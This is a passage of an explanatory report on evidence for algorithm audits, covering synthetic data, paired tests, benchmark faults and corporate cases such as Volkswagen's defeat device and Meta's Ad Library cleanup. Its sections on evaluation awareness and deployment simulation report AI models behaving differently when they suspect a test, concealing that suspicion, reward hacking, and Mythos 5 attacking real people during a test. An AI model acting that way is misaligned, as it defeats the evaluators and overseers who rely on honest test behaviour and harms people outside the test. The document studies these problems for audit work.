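**Synthetic data.** The researchers fitted four general-purpose generators to 7,500 parole records and 20,000 insurance records, and drew 100 synthetic files from each. Whenever the real data showed a disparity, the synthetic files understated it. The PrivBayes files always showed the groups as equal, with the same intervals whether the real disparity was large or small. Files from the copula model and the two GANs (CTGAN and a copula hybrid) did show some difference between the high- and low-disparity cases. For the three generators with tabulated results, fewer than 1%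 of estimates in the high-disparity cases fell inside the right interval, and no more than 8% did with the original labels.

A small random sample of real records did better. With 3% of the auditor's records, or about 230 people for the parole model, 18% to 26% of estimates fell inside the interval. An auditor would have learned more about the disparity from those 230 real parolees than from 7,500 synthetic ones produced by one of these generators.

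### How an average error can hide a lost finding

Yuan and Wang (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*. In their scheme, the auditor receives the real data, immediately makes a synthetic copy, and discards the original. The auditor then holds nothing sensitive for hackers to steal, and can still use the copy to test future models.

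They tried this on three public datasets: Adult (about 30,000 people from the 1994 American census), COMPAS (about 7,000 criminal defendants) and Diabetes (about 100,000 patients). Their generator, MST, won a 2018 competition run by the American standards agency NIST. They set ε at 1, made 100 synthetic files for each experiment, and ran existing prediction models on the real and synthetic data. For each model, they compared six measures of the disparity between women and men. The average difference between the real and synthetic results was below 0.1 in every experiment, which they took as evidence that synthetic data are a good approximation for fairness audits.

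Their own tables do not support that conclusion. On the Adult data, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) had a demographic parity gap of 0.193 on real people and 0.011 on synthetic ones, so about 94% of the disparity disappeared. The average difference across the measures was still only 0.078, because several of the others were close to zero in both datasets.

An uninformative generator, whose synthetic data never show a disparity on any measure, provides a baseline for the average error. Its error on each measure would equal the real disparity, so its average error would equal the average real disparity. The last column gives this baseline, calculated from the values Yuan and Wang report.

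| Data and model | Parity gap, real | Parity gap, synthetic | Average error | Average error if every disparity were zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 0.1933 | 0.0114 | 0.0775 | 0.0919 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.0139 | 0.0047 | 0.0829 | 0.0968 |
| Adult, nearest neighbours | 0.1721 | 0.0046 | 0.0945 | 0.1106 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.1310 | 0.0809 | 0.0727 | 0.0870 |
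| Diabetes, random forest | 0.0135 | 0.0015 | 0.0078 | 0.0108 |

The useless generator would pass the 0.1 test in four of the five experiments, with errors only slightly larger than the real generator's. An auditor who tolerated parity gaps of up to 0.1 would have objected to three of these models on the real data but to none on the synthetic data.

Yuan and Wang acknowledge some larger errors but attribute them to measures of how often a model's predictions prove correct for each group, which they consider harder to approximate. That can't be the whole explanation, because the largest error for the Adult random forest is in demographic parity, the simplest of the six measures.

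A more likely explanation is the design of the generator. MST connects the columns in a tree, choosing the links that carry the most information. With 14 columns, the tree has only 13 direct links out of 91 possible pairs. If sex and a feature that affects the model's predictions are not directly linked, the synthetic data preserves their relationship only to the extent that the columns between them carry it, as with the career breaks in the hiring example. The noise may also have weakened the links the tree did include.

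Synthetic data can also overstate disparities. On the COMPAS data, the difference between the sexes in false positive rates rose from 0.025 with real data to 0.080 with synthetic data, and the difference in true positive rates rose from 0.018 to 0.083. An auditor therefore could not have corrected the results by assuming that every real disparity was larger than it looked.

### Better results when the generator keeps the right link

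Yuan and Wang report that their synthetic data became more accurate when they made the generator keep the link between sex and the real outcome. In Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' scheme, the platform runs its model on its own records and then fits a generator to the records and predictions together. They set the generator to preserve every combination of group, real outcome and prediction that their fairness measures use, along with 12 randomly chosen pairs of other columns.

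On the Adult data and a larger census dataset, the estimates came close to the true values for demographic parity and two other measures at ε = 10, which is a very weak privacy guarantee. With smaller privacy budgets the errors grew, and on the larger dataset the estimates from synthetic data became unstable. Randomised response was more predictable on that dataset but needed a larger budget to reach the same accuracy.

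Garcia Bourrée and colleagues compared their method with a weak baseline, an auditor who knows nothing about the platform's users and fills in each column at random. A more realistic test in the same paper shows why auditors want data that resemble the platform's own. The researchers audited a model trained on Californians using data on real people from other American states. The model's true parity gap between the sexes was 0.01, but the estimates were wrong by 0.13 on average, enough to make a nearly equal model look unfair.

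*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) also reports good results, in this case for audits where no single dataset has all the needed attributes. For example, a bank may hold its customers' savings and occupations but not their race, while a census holds occupation and race. Ramineni and colleagues combined such pairs of datasets through the shared column and generated complete records. On three public datasets, fairness measures calculated from the generated records were mostly close to those from the real data. In the best cases for the Adult data, the error was 0.002 in the disparate impact ratio for sex and 0.003 in the average odds difference for race. Errors for age in a German credit dataset were larger.

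They also tried CTGAN. Although it was trained on the complete records, it preserved the link between group and outcome less well than the combined datasets did. On the Adult data, its error for race was 0.132, against 0.002 for the combined datasets, where zero means a perfect match. Zaccour and colleagues also got poor results from CTGAN.

How well the combined data work depends on an assumption, which in its simplest version is that race is unrelated to savings and loan outcomes among people with the same occupation. If that is false, the combined data will hide part of the disparity. Ramineni and colleagues made their separate datasets by splitting complete ones, so the two halves described the same population. A bank's customers and a national census would not match as well.

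### Smaller groups get worse copies

Audits are often meant to protect minorities, and synthetic data generators tend to reproduce minorities' data less accurately. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, using nearly 490,000 American survey records with about ten times as many white people as black people. For every pair of columns, they calculated what share of the synthetic records would have to change for the pair to match the real data.

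With the AIM generator at ε = 10, the average was 2.0% for white men and 8.2% for black men. Without any privacy noise, the figures were 3.2% and 12.0%, so noise was not the main cause of the gap. A single generator for everyone tends to fit the largest group's patterns, and it also has fewer records to learn from for smaller groups.

Fitting a separate generator to each group helped considerably when no noise was added, cutting AIM's error for black men from 12.0% to 3.0%. At ε = 1, the error fell only from 8.6% to 8.1%, because strong noise overwhelms the patterns in a small group. These figures measure how well the synthetic records match the real ones, not whether an audit would reach the right verdict, but the errors are largest for the group that an audit for racial bias most needs to describe correctly.

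The choice of generator also matters. *MedEqualizer* (2025) fitted three GANs to the same hospital records. CTGAN produced too few white patients who survived, especially older women, while another of the GANs represented the same patients almost adequately. An auditee could therefore try several generators and hand over the file that makes its system look fairest. It could do the same with repeated draws from one generator. Either approach would repeat the selection problem that arises with real records. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* recommends checking quality separately for each subgroup, since a good overall score can hide a failure in a small one.

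### Who makes the copy, and who checks it

Yuan and Wang propose that the auditor make the synthetic data, which lets the auditor choose the generator and stops the auditee from picking the most favourable of several synthetic datasets. But the auditor must first receive the real data, and could measure the disparity in them before discarding them. The scheme makes sense as a way to store data safely for later audits, but it doesn't help an auditor whom the company refuses to show real records. A regulator or another trusted body could hold the real data and make the synthetic copy, provided the company supplied complete records.

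If the auditee makes the file, the auditor needs to know how far it departs from the real data on the measure in question. General scores for realism are not enough. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, explain that data holders commonly compare all pairs of columns in the real and synthetic data, but that a good match there usually doesn't guarantee a match on a more complex analysis. The remedy is to compare the two datasets on the exact analysis that the auditor will run. But then, they point out, the holder could release the result of that analysis and skip the synthetic data.

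This objection applies to the scheme of Garcia Bourrée and colleagues. Their generator works because it preserves the counts that define the fairness measures, and the platform could publish those counts with noise instead. The synthetic file would help only if the auditor wanted to explore other questions, and the scheme doesn't ensure accurate answers to those.

A synthetic file that answered every possible audit question accurately would expose the people it was meant to protect. Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003 that sufficiently accurate answers to enough simple questions about a dataset let an attacker reconstruct most of its records, a result that Kulynych and colleagues cite. The United States Census Bureau accepted this limit when it protected its 2020 results. It designed its procedure to keep a chosen set of important statistics accurate, such as the population counts used to draw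 electoral districts.

In *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, a plain-language summary of their study, Zaccour and colleagues write that synthetic data are "not the answer". They want organisations to publish aggregate statistics as a minimum, and to let auditors work with real individual records through secure access or remote analysis.

When outsiders can get only a synthetic file, *ProxyGuard* (Mahato and Dhungana, 2026) describes a stricter way to test it. Researchers first write down the claim the file must support and the largest error they will accept. They also set aside a random sample of real records that nobody uses to build or choose the file. They open the sample only after these steps, then compare its results with the file's. If they test several candidate files, they require stronger evidence for each, because one of many might pass by luck. The result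 can be that the file is valid, that its error exceeds the limit, or that the evidence is inconclusive.

Mahato and Dhungana also distinguish between a good file and a reliable generator. One file may succeed by chance, so a claim about the generator requires many independent draws, not hand-picked ones. Their tests cover prediction errors, so an auditor would have to adapt the method to measure a parity gap. An independent party would also have to hold the sealed records.

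*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) uses a generator's errors on earlier tasks to set the width of a confidence interval for a new one. An auditor could then do without a fresh sample of real data, but only if the new task resembles the earlier ones. A generator that performed well on ten lenders with small disparities might still fail on an eleventh with a large disparity.

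Small groups remain the hardest case for such checks. Mahato and Dhungana require researchers to register each claim about a subgroup separately, and report that claims about small groups often remain unresolved. A sealed sample with only 40 members of a minority may be too small to show whether the synthetic file describes that group correctly, even if the file contains 40,000 members of it.

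## What can tests on invented cases show?

An auditor who has too few real records of a minority group can write new ones. Constructed test cases expose nobody's private life, and an auditor can make them without the auditee's help. They provide the strongest evidence when the auditor makes them in pairs.

### Changing one thing at a time

In a *paired test*, the auditor submits two cases that differ in a single attribute, such as the name on a CV or the sex of a patient, and compares the results. If a hiring program recommends a man and rejects a woman whose CV is otherwise identical, their experience cannot explain the difference. The method comes from labour economics, where Bertrand and Mullainathan reported in 2004 that employers called back applicants with White-sounding names more often than equally qualified ones with Black-sounding names. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application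 Tracking System* (2026) calls such tests the gold standard for causal claims about discrimination, because the comparison is part of the design. An auditor with real records has to work out which of the many differences between male and female applicants led to a disparity.

Software is easier to test this way than employers are. An employer would notice the same CV arriving under two names, but an auditor can submit it to a program as often as necessary. If the program always gives the same answer to the same input, a single pair of CVs that differ only in name and get different results proves that the name matters. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same CV may pass once and fail the next time, and the auditor has to test many pairs.

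Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs. The program recommends both applicants in 400 pairs, neither in 520, only the man in 60 and only the woman in 20. If sex made no difference, each of the 80 split pairs would be equally likely to favour the man or the woman, and a division as uneven as 60 to 20 would arise by chance about once in 100,000 tests. The recommendation rates are 46% for men and 42% for women. Pairing makes this difference easier to detect because it removes the variation between CVs. If the auditor had compared 1,000 men with 1,000 unrelated women and found the same rates, the margin of error on the 4-point difference would have been about 4.3 percentage points, too wide to rule out chance.

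*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies the method to language models. The researchers built four pairs of fictitious candidates for each of 6,006 real job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total. In each pair, one candidate had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They drew the names at random from lists used in earlier experiments, so that no single name's associations with age or class could determine the result. They took the candidates' schools and employers from databases matched to each job's area and industry.

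Paired tests of language models have produced conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises several of them. One test with 750,000 prompts found that hiring and salary recommendations favoured White female-sounding names. Another, using 42 prompt templates, found that models gave worse advice for names associated with women and racial minorities, and the worst for Black women. Vohra and Ravikiran then tried to replicate such findings in hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only by name and an analysis plan fixed in advance. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Without a correction, 36 comparisons at the usual 5% level would produce about two false alarms on average. Whether the model rated applicants or ranked them affected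 the results about as much as the names did.

These findings could all be correct, since each holds for particular models, prompts and answer formats. To find out whether an employer's tool discriminates, an auditor should therefore test that tool with the employer's prompt and answer format, rather than test the general-purpose model it is built on.

### Why a paired test does not give a rate

A paired test can prove that a system treats two groups differently in some cases, but how often this happens in real use depends on who applies. Suppose a hiring program ignores sex when applicants are clearly strong or clearly weak, but recommends 60% of borderline men and 40% of borderline women. An auditor who invents 1,000 borderline pairs will find a gap of 20 points. If only one real applicant in twenty is borderline, the average effect across all applicants is one point. An auditor who invents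 only excellent candidates will find no gap. Both auditors ran their tests correctly, but neither measured the program's effect on real applicants. An auditor could measure that by swapping the names on a random sample of real CVs, which requires access to the CVs.

A paired test also misses any harm that works through the attributes it holds fixed. In the earlier hiring example, career breaks lowered applicants' chances and were more common among the women. Both CVs in a pair have the same career history, so no pair would reveal that the penalty affects women more often.

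Changing the name may not be enough to change the applicant's apparent group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone, and that the prose of a CV can reveal a person's identity even with the name removed. A program could pass a test on names and still discriminate against people who write in a certain way.

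### Five invented French families

In 2023, La Quadrature du Net examined an algorithm that gives each recipient of French family benefits a score between 0 and 1. A high score leads the benefits agency to check for overpayments. *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries* describes how the group obtained the source code of two versions used between 2010 and 2018, with a few variables still hidden. The agency refused to release the version then in use.

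The group invented five households with two children each, filled in about thirty variables for each, and ran them through the old code. A well-off family scored much lower than a couple on minimum income benefits or a family with a disabled worker. The group described the scores as "for information only" because it had to make many assumptions about the missing details.

The code alone proved that low income and unemployment raised a person's score. The invented families helped show how the variables combined. The group found that the algorithm targeted single parents without needing a variable that identified them. One variable counted the months of work in a household over a year, which can reach 24 for a couple but only 12 for a single parent. This is good evidence of how the old algorithm worked, but it doesn't show how many single parents the agency investigated or whether the newer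 version treated them the same way.

Other evidence has since supported the group's conclusion. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, a journalistic investigation, also found that the model gave higher scores to vulnerable people, including single parents and people on disability benefits. The agency published its current code on 15 January 2026. A press release on the website of ENAR, an anti-racism network, states that an internal study by the agency in 2025 found that the algorithm had discriminatory effects. SAF's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026) reports that France's rights ombudswoman confirmed the discrimination in a court submission. Both documents come from the coalition suing the agency.

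### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

An auditor can test a hiring program with invented CVs because the program has one task. General-purpose language models have many uses, so auditors and developers rely heavily on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. This produces a score, such as "94% on a test of harmlessness", that someone has to interpret.

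This is a question of construct validity. A benchmark of blunt requests for bomb-making instructions may measure only how well a model recognises blunt requests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. An exam taken without calculators uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it does not predict how the model will handle larger numbers.

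Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Most of the articles defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, and harmlessness was among the concepts without an agreed meaning. Constructed tasks appeared in 40.7% of the benchmarks, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

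These figures count missing precautions, and a benchmark may measure the right thing even if its designers never checked. The figures also depend on the experts' judgement. When two experts reviewed the same article, their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. Still, an auditor who chooses a published benchmark by its name will find no evidence that the name is accurate roughly half the time.

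One way to check a benchmark is to alter its questions. The score should stay the same when only the layout changes, but it should change when an edit reverses the correct answer. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran such checks on five safety benchmarks with two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). They also recorded the faults they found in their own software.

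Several of these faults would have produced false conclusions:

- The software relabelled the answer options in a place that the scoring code never read. On two benchmarks, every question "altered" in this way reached the model unchanged, which would have made the model look perfectly stable.
- A program that extracted answers from the model's text understood only 44% of them on one benchmark and counted the rest as wrong.
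- One model scored 99% on a test of social stereotypes, apparently an excellent result. The software had marked the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct answer, so the score meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype.
- While repairing another fault, the researchers introduced a new one that made the scoring code give the same default answer to most questions. Changes of layout then had exactly no effect.

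Some test results remain ambiguous even with better software. One model's answers did not change when researchers swapped the social groups in a question, which is how a perfectly fair model would behave. But it got only 34% of the three-option questions right, so it may have been guessing.

Li and colleagues graded their ten combinations of model and benchmark by how trustworthy the evidence was. None could reach the highest grade, "confirmatory", because two of the six checks it required were still only proposals. Li and colleagues draw no conclusion about the benchmarks themselves. Their work shows that such faults occur, but a single case study can't establish how common they are.

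The faults matter particularly to an auditor who receives only final scores. Each fault produced ordinary-looking numbers, and the researchers caught the one they had themselves introduced only by inspecting the probabilities behind the scores. They recommend that auditors publish a record of the faults they find and how each one changed the results.

### When the model suspects a test

A scenario can measure the right thing and be scored accurately but still mislead an auditor if the model recognises it as a test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. An older hiring program applies the same formula to invented and real CVs, but a language model may behave differently if it detects signs that a situation is artificial.

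The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before their release. Its article *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model follows its intended goals. The technical report behind the article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

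Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 invented scenarios, but in 960 of them it writes that it may be under test. The rule of three would normally give an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of bad behaviour. If the auditor counts only the 40 scenarios in which the model did not mention a test, the bound rises to about 7%. Those 40 are probably not typical of real use either.

Discarding the other 960 cases altogether would be too harsh, because a model can consider that it might be under test and still act as it otherwise would. How far an auditor should discount good behaviour depends on how much the suspicion changes the model's actions, which is harder to measure than the suspicion itself.

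Anthropic has tried to measure part of this by examining its models' internal activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the results Anthropic published for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, Anthropic found internal evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety. cheema objects that the company offers little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a serious gap, because an auditor needs that estimate to correct the test results.

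AISI's 96% covers cases in which the model considered that it might be being tested, while Anthropic's 43% covers only cases in which a belief that it was being tested appeared to influence a choice.

An auditor who reads only what a model writes may also miss the model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor had identified 72% and disclosed its awareness in 11%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

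Bad behaviour in a test keeps more of its value as evidence than good behaviour does. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A model that mistakes real people for simulated ones is dangerous even if it would not attack people it knew were real.

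Improvement between models is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Either would produce the same good results in an invented scenario, so more scenarios of this kind will not show which explanation is right.

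### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can avoid much of this problem by testing a new model on conversations that people had with an older one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI draws user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic and deletes whatever came after each one. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release.

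The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates used to check them. The new model showed evaluation awareness far less often in these simulations than in traditional tests, and about as often as in real traffic.

The researchers compared the method with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half after a new release. The simulations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts in 7, about as good as tossing a coin. Both sets of prompts were real, one random and the other selected, so the comparison did not test invented prompts. But designers of invented prompts also choose cases that are likely to cause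 trouble, and a model's performance on those need not reflect its performance in ordinary use.

The simulations could also have revealed a problem that nobody had thought to test for, whereas an invented test usually begins with someone's idea of what might go wrong. GPT-5.1 had developed a habit that the researchers call "calculator hacking", a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to earn high scores in training without doing what its developers wanted. Williams and colleagues found in hindsight that an automated search through the simulated replies would have exposed calculator hacking before release.

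The same behaviour produced the largest error in the forecasts for GPT-5.4. The simulations predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. This seems to have happened mainly because the simulated tools did not work quite like the real ones. On average, the forecasts were also no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they did better when rates changed substantially. OpenAI used the same automated graders before and after release, so any misbehaviour that the graders cannot detect would be missing from both the forecast and the measured rate.

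This kind of evidence requires a company to process many private conversations. OpenAI automatically removed identifying information and publishes only overall rates. It used conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it left out temporary chats, business customers and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. Even with names removed, a colleague might recognise someone who describes an unusual illness or a dispute at work in enough detail.

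Excluding temporary chats and conversations from people who opt out of data use protects users but weakens any claim about all conversations. People may well make these choices because they are discussing something sensitive. If a model gives worse answers in such conversations, the measured rate of bad answers will be too low.

Outsiders can repeat the test with WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, in place of OpenAI's private logs, which they cannot access. OpenAI reports that rates of misbehaviour on WildChat were "surprisingly predictive" of the rates in its own traffic, and Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were weaker than those from private data but still informative. By the rule of three, an auditor with 100,000 WildChat conversations has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of any misbehaviour that occurs in 0.003% of conversations.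 The auditor would still need access to the model before its release and would have to consider whether the developer had trained it on WildChat.

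## When has selected or staged evidence misled regulators, researchers or users?

In each of the five cases below, regulators, researchers or hospitals relied on evidence that a company had produced or chosen. Not all involve AI, but they show how such evidence fails and how outsiders find out. Two of the companies admitted they had meant to deceive, and one made a mistake that damaged its own image.

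### Volkswagen's laboratory tests

Some AI models behave better when they detect signs of a test, and Volkswagen designed diesel cars to reduce their emissions when they detected one. Manufacturers need a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell cars in the United States, and California's Air Resources Board issues its own. Volkswagen's applications included passing results from the federal emissions test, in which a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen employees also met officials from both agencies and described the emissions controls in detail.

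They did not mention that software in the cars recognised the test sequence and weakened the emissions controls the rest of the time. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the American limit, according to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted in its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. The laboratory figures were accurate for the test itself (internal validity) but did not reflect how the cars performed on the road (external validity), and repeating the test would have produced the same figures.

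Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. Two of the three vehicles they tested were Volkswagen diesels, which emitted up to about 40 times the limit. The sample was too small to estimate the average Volkswagen's emissions, but it showed that cars could pass in the laboratory and fail badly on the road.

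The road tests did not show why, and Volkswagen hid the reason for the next 17 months. Its employees learned of the results in March 2014, and supervisors decided to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. The California board asked increasingly specific questions and ran further tests of its own. In October 2014, Volkswagen employees told the board that driving patterns and technical issues were to blame. In March 2015, employees of Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, assured the board that their larger diesel engines did not have the problem, although the cars with those engines also had a defeat device. The board approved those cars the next day.

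The regulators' strongest leverage was their power to withhold approval, and they threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models. The company prepared a script that would have kept the secret at a meeting with the board on 19 August 2015, but an employee disobeyed instructions and revealed that some of the cars controlled their emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. Volkswagen admitted the deception two weeks later but kept denying it for the larger engines until November.

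Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars by means of false statements, the U.S. Department of Justice announced. The penalties were $2.8 billion in the criminal case and $1.5 billion in the civil one, according to the department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The deception was deliberate. According to the statement of facts, a supervisor approved the software in 2006 and told the people in the room, in substance, not to get caught. About 585,000 cars with such software were sold in the United States before the scheme ended.

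### The missing half of Facebook's American users

Social Science One, a research consortium, gave academics access to a very large Facebook dataset, which they used to study how misinformation spreads. The dataset covered every web address that users had shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017. For each address, it gave the number of views, clicks, shares and reactions, broken down by user traits such as age, gender, country and political leaning.

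The US data left out everyone whose political leaning Facebook could not detect, which was about half of its American users. The researchers knew about the threshold of 100 public shares, which Facebook had disclosed, but not about this omission.

Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, discovered the error in 2021 when he compared the consortium's data with figures Facebook had published about its most popular posts and found that they did not match (Feinberg, *Independent*; ETCentric, *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*). By then, researchers had been using the data for about two years.

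Facebook blamed a technical error, apologised and supplied corrected data. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who had co-chaired the consortium, called the episode "a fundamental breach of promises", as quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. He argued that governments should force social media companies to set up secure data-sharing programmes.

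One research team could measure what the error had done to its results. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, compared the share of clicks that went to fake news in December 2018 according to several sources:

| Source | Share of clicks that went to fake news |
|---|---|
| Facebook's original data | 10% |
| Facebook's corrected data | 7% |
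| Nielsen's representative sample, limited to web addresses in Facebook's data | 7% |
| Nielsen's representative sample, all clicks from Facebook | 2.5% |

The disclosed threshold therefore distorted the estimate of fake news more than the undisclosed omission did. Among the links that people view, fake news is more likely than other material to be shared publicly, so a dataset limited to widely shared links exaggerates its prevalence. Because Allen and colleagues knew about the threshold, they could apply the same restriction to Nielsen's data, which raised the figure from 2.5% to 7%. They could not adjust for the missing users because they did not know about them. Their original article, published weeks before Facebook announced the error, contained an unexplained difference between 10% and 7%. The difference disappeared in the corrected data, which showed that the missing users had caused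 it, but at the time another cause, such as people's use of phones rather than computers, was just as plausible.

There is no evidence that Facebook meant to mislead anyone, and it seems unlikely, since the error made the platform look worse than it was. The effect on other studies may have been larger. For instance, a researcher studying how politically divided Facebook's users are would have had no data on users who showed no political leaning.

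Meta, Facebook's parent company, later worked with independent scientists to study whether its recommendation algorithm polarises users. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) reports that this project also drew criticism because the algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study.

### Meta's Ad Library

Meta's Ad Library is a public database where anyone can search ads on Facebook and Instagram by keyword. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using it to see how many scams Meta was letting through, such as fraudulent investment schemes and fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Reuters described Meta's response in an investigation based on the company's internal documents (reprinted in Carrier Management, 2025).

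Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most when looking for scams. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from the ad library and Meta's platforms. Near the end, they found fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing. Japan did not introduce the rule Meta had feared, which would have required the company to verify every advertiser's identity.

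The regulators did not know that Meta had prepared for their searches. Suppose that Facebook carries 10,000 scam ads in a country, and that the regulators' keywords match 500 of them. Deleting those 500 removes only 5% of the scam ads, but the regulators' searches would then find none. The search results had been at least a rough guide to the rest of the platform, but after the deletions they showed only how thoroughly Meta had searched for the same words.

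Meta then extended the tactic to other countries. One internal document described a list of keywords for each country "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". Meta also changed the library so that searches showed only active ads by default, which hid scams it had already caught. Staff wrote that they wanted to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

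Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that removing scam ads from the library was not misleading, because Meta was also removing them from its platforms. He said that fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platforms, and that user reports of scams had halved in the past year. Deleting a scam ad does protect people, whatever the motive. But Stone's argument about the library holds only if Meta looked equally hard for scams that regulators were unlikely to search for, and the documents describe an effort aimed at the regulators' searches.

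A consumer group made a more serious accusation in a 2026 lawsuit. According to PPC Land, the complaint alleges that Meta removed fraudulent ads only from the results that regulators saw. Reuters, however, reported that the ads disappeared for everyone.

The leaked documents revealed the clean-up. It would have been hard to detect from the library, since a search that finds no scams looks the same whether a platform is clean or has prepared for the search. Some governments had evidence that deleting search results could not change. In February 2024, police in Singapore reported that more than 90% of the country's social media fraud victims had been scammed through Facebook or Instagram, a figure that came from victims rather than the library.

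Officials have since sued Meta over scam advertising in general. Santa Clara County in California sued in May 2026 (Wagner, 2026, *Santa Clara County is suing Meta*). In October, Rhode Island became the first American state to do so, according to its Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). Meta called that suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in a year (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*).

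On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam ads or taken effective measures against them (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission had found millions of such ads, which had appeared on users' screens billions of times in the European Union. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide annual turnover. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026). The findings concern Meta's risk assessments and safeguards, not the Ad Library. The documents are strong evidence that staff set out to shape what regulators saw, but no court has ruled on whether Meta meant to deceive them.

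### Cruise and the end of a crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over and stopped. Then, without detecting that she was underneath, it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (Local News Matters, 2024).

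Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Its report left out the dragging, according to Claims Journal (2024). Without that detail, the report described a crash in which a human driver caused the collision and the taxi stopped. It gave no sign of a serious fault in the taxi's software, which had failed to recognise that a person was under the car.

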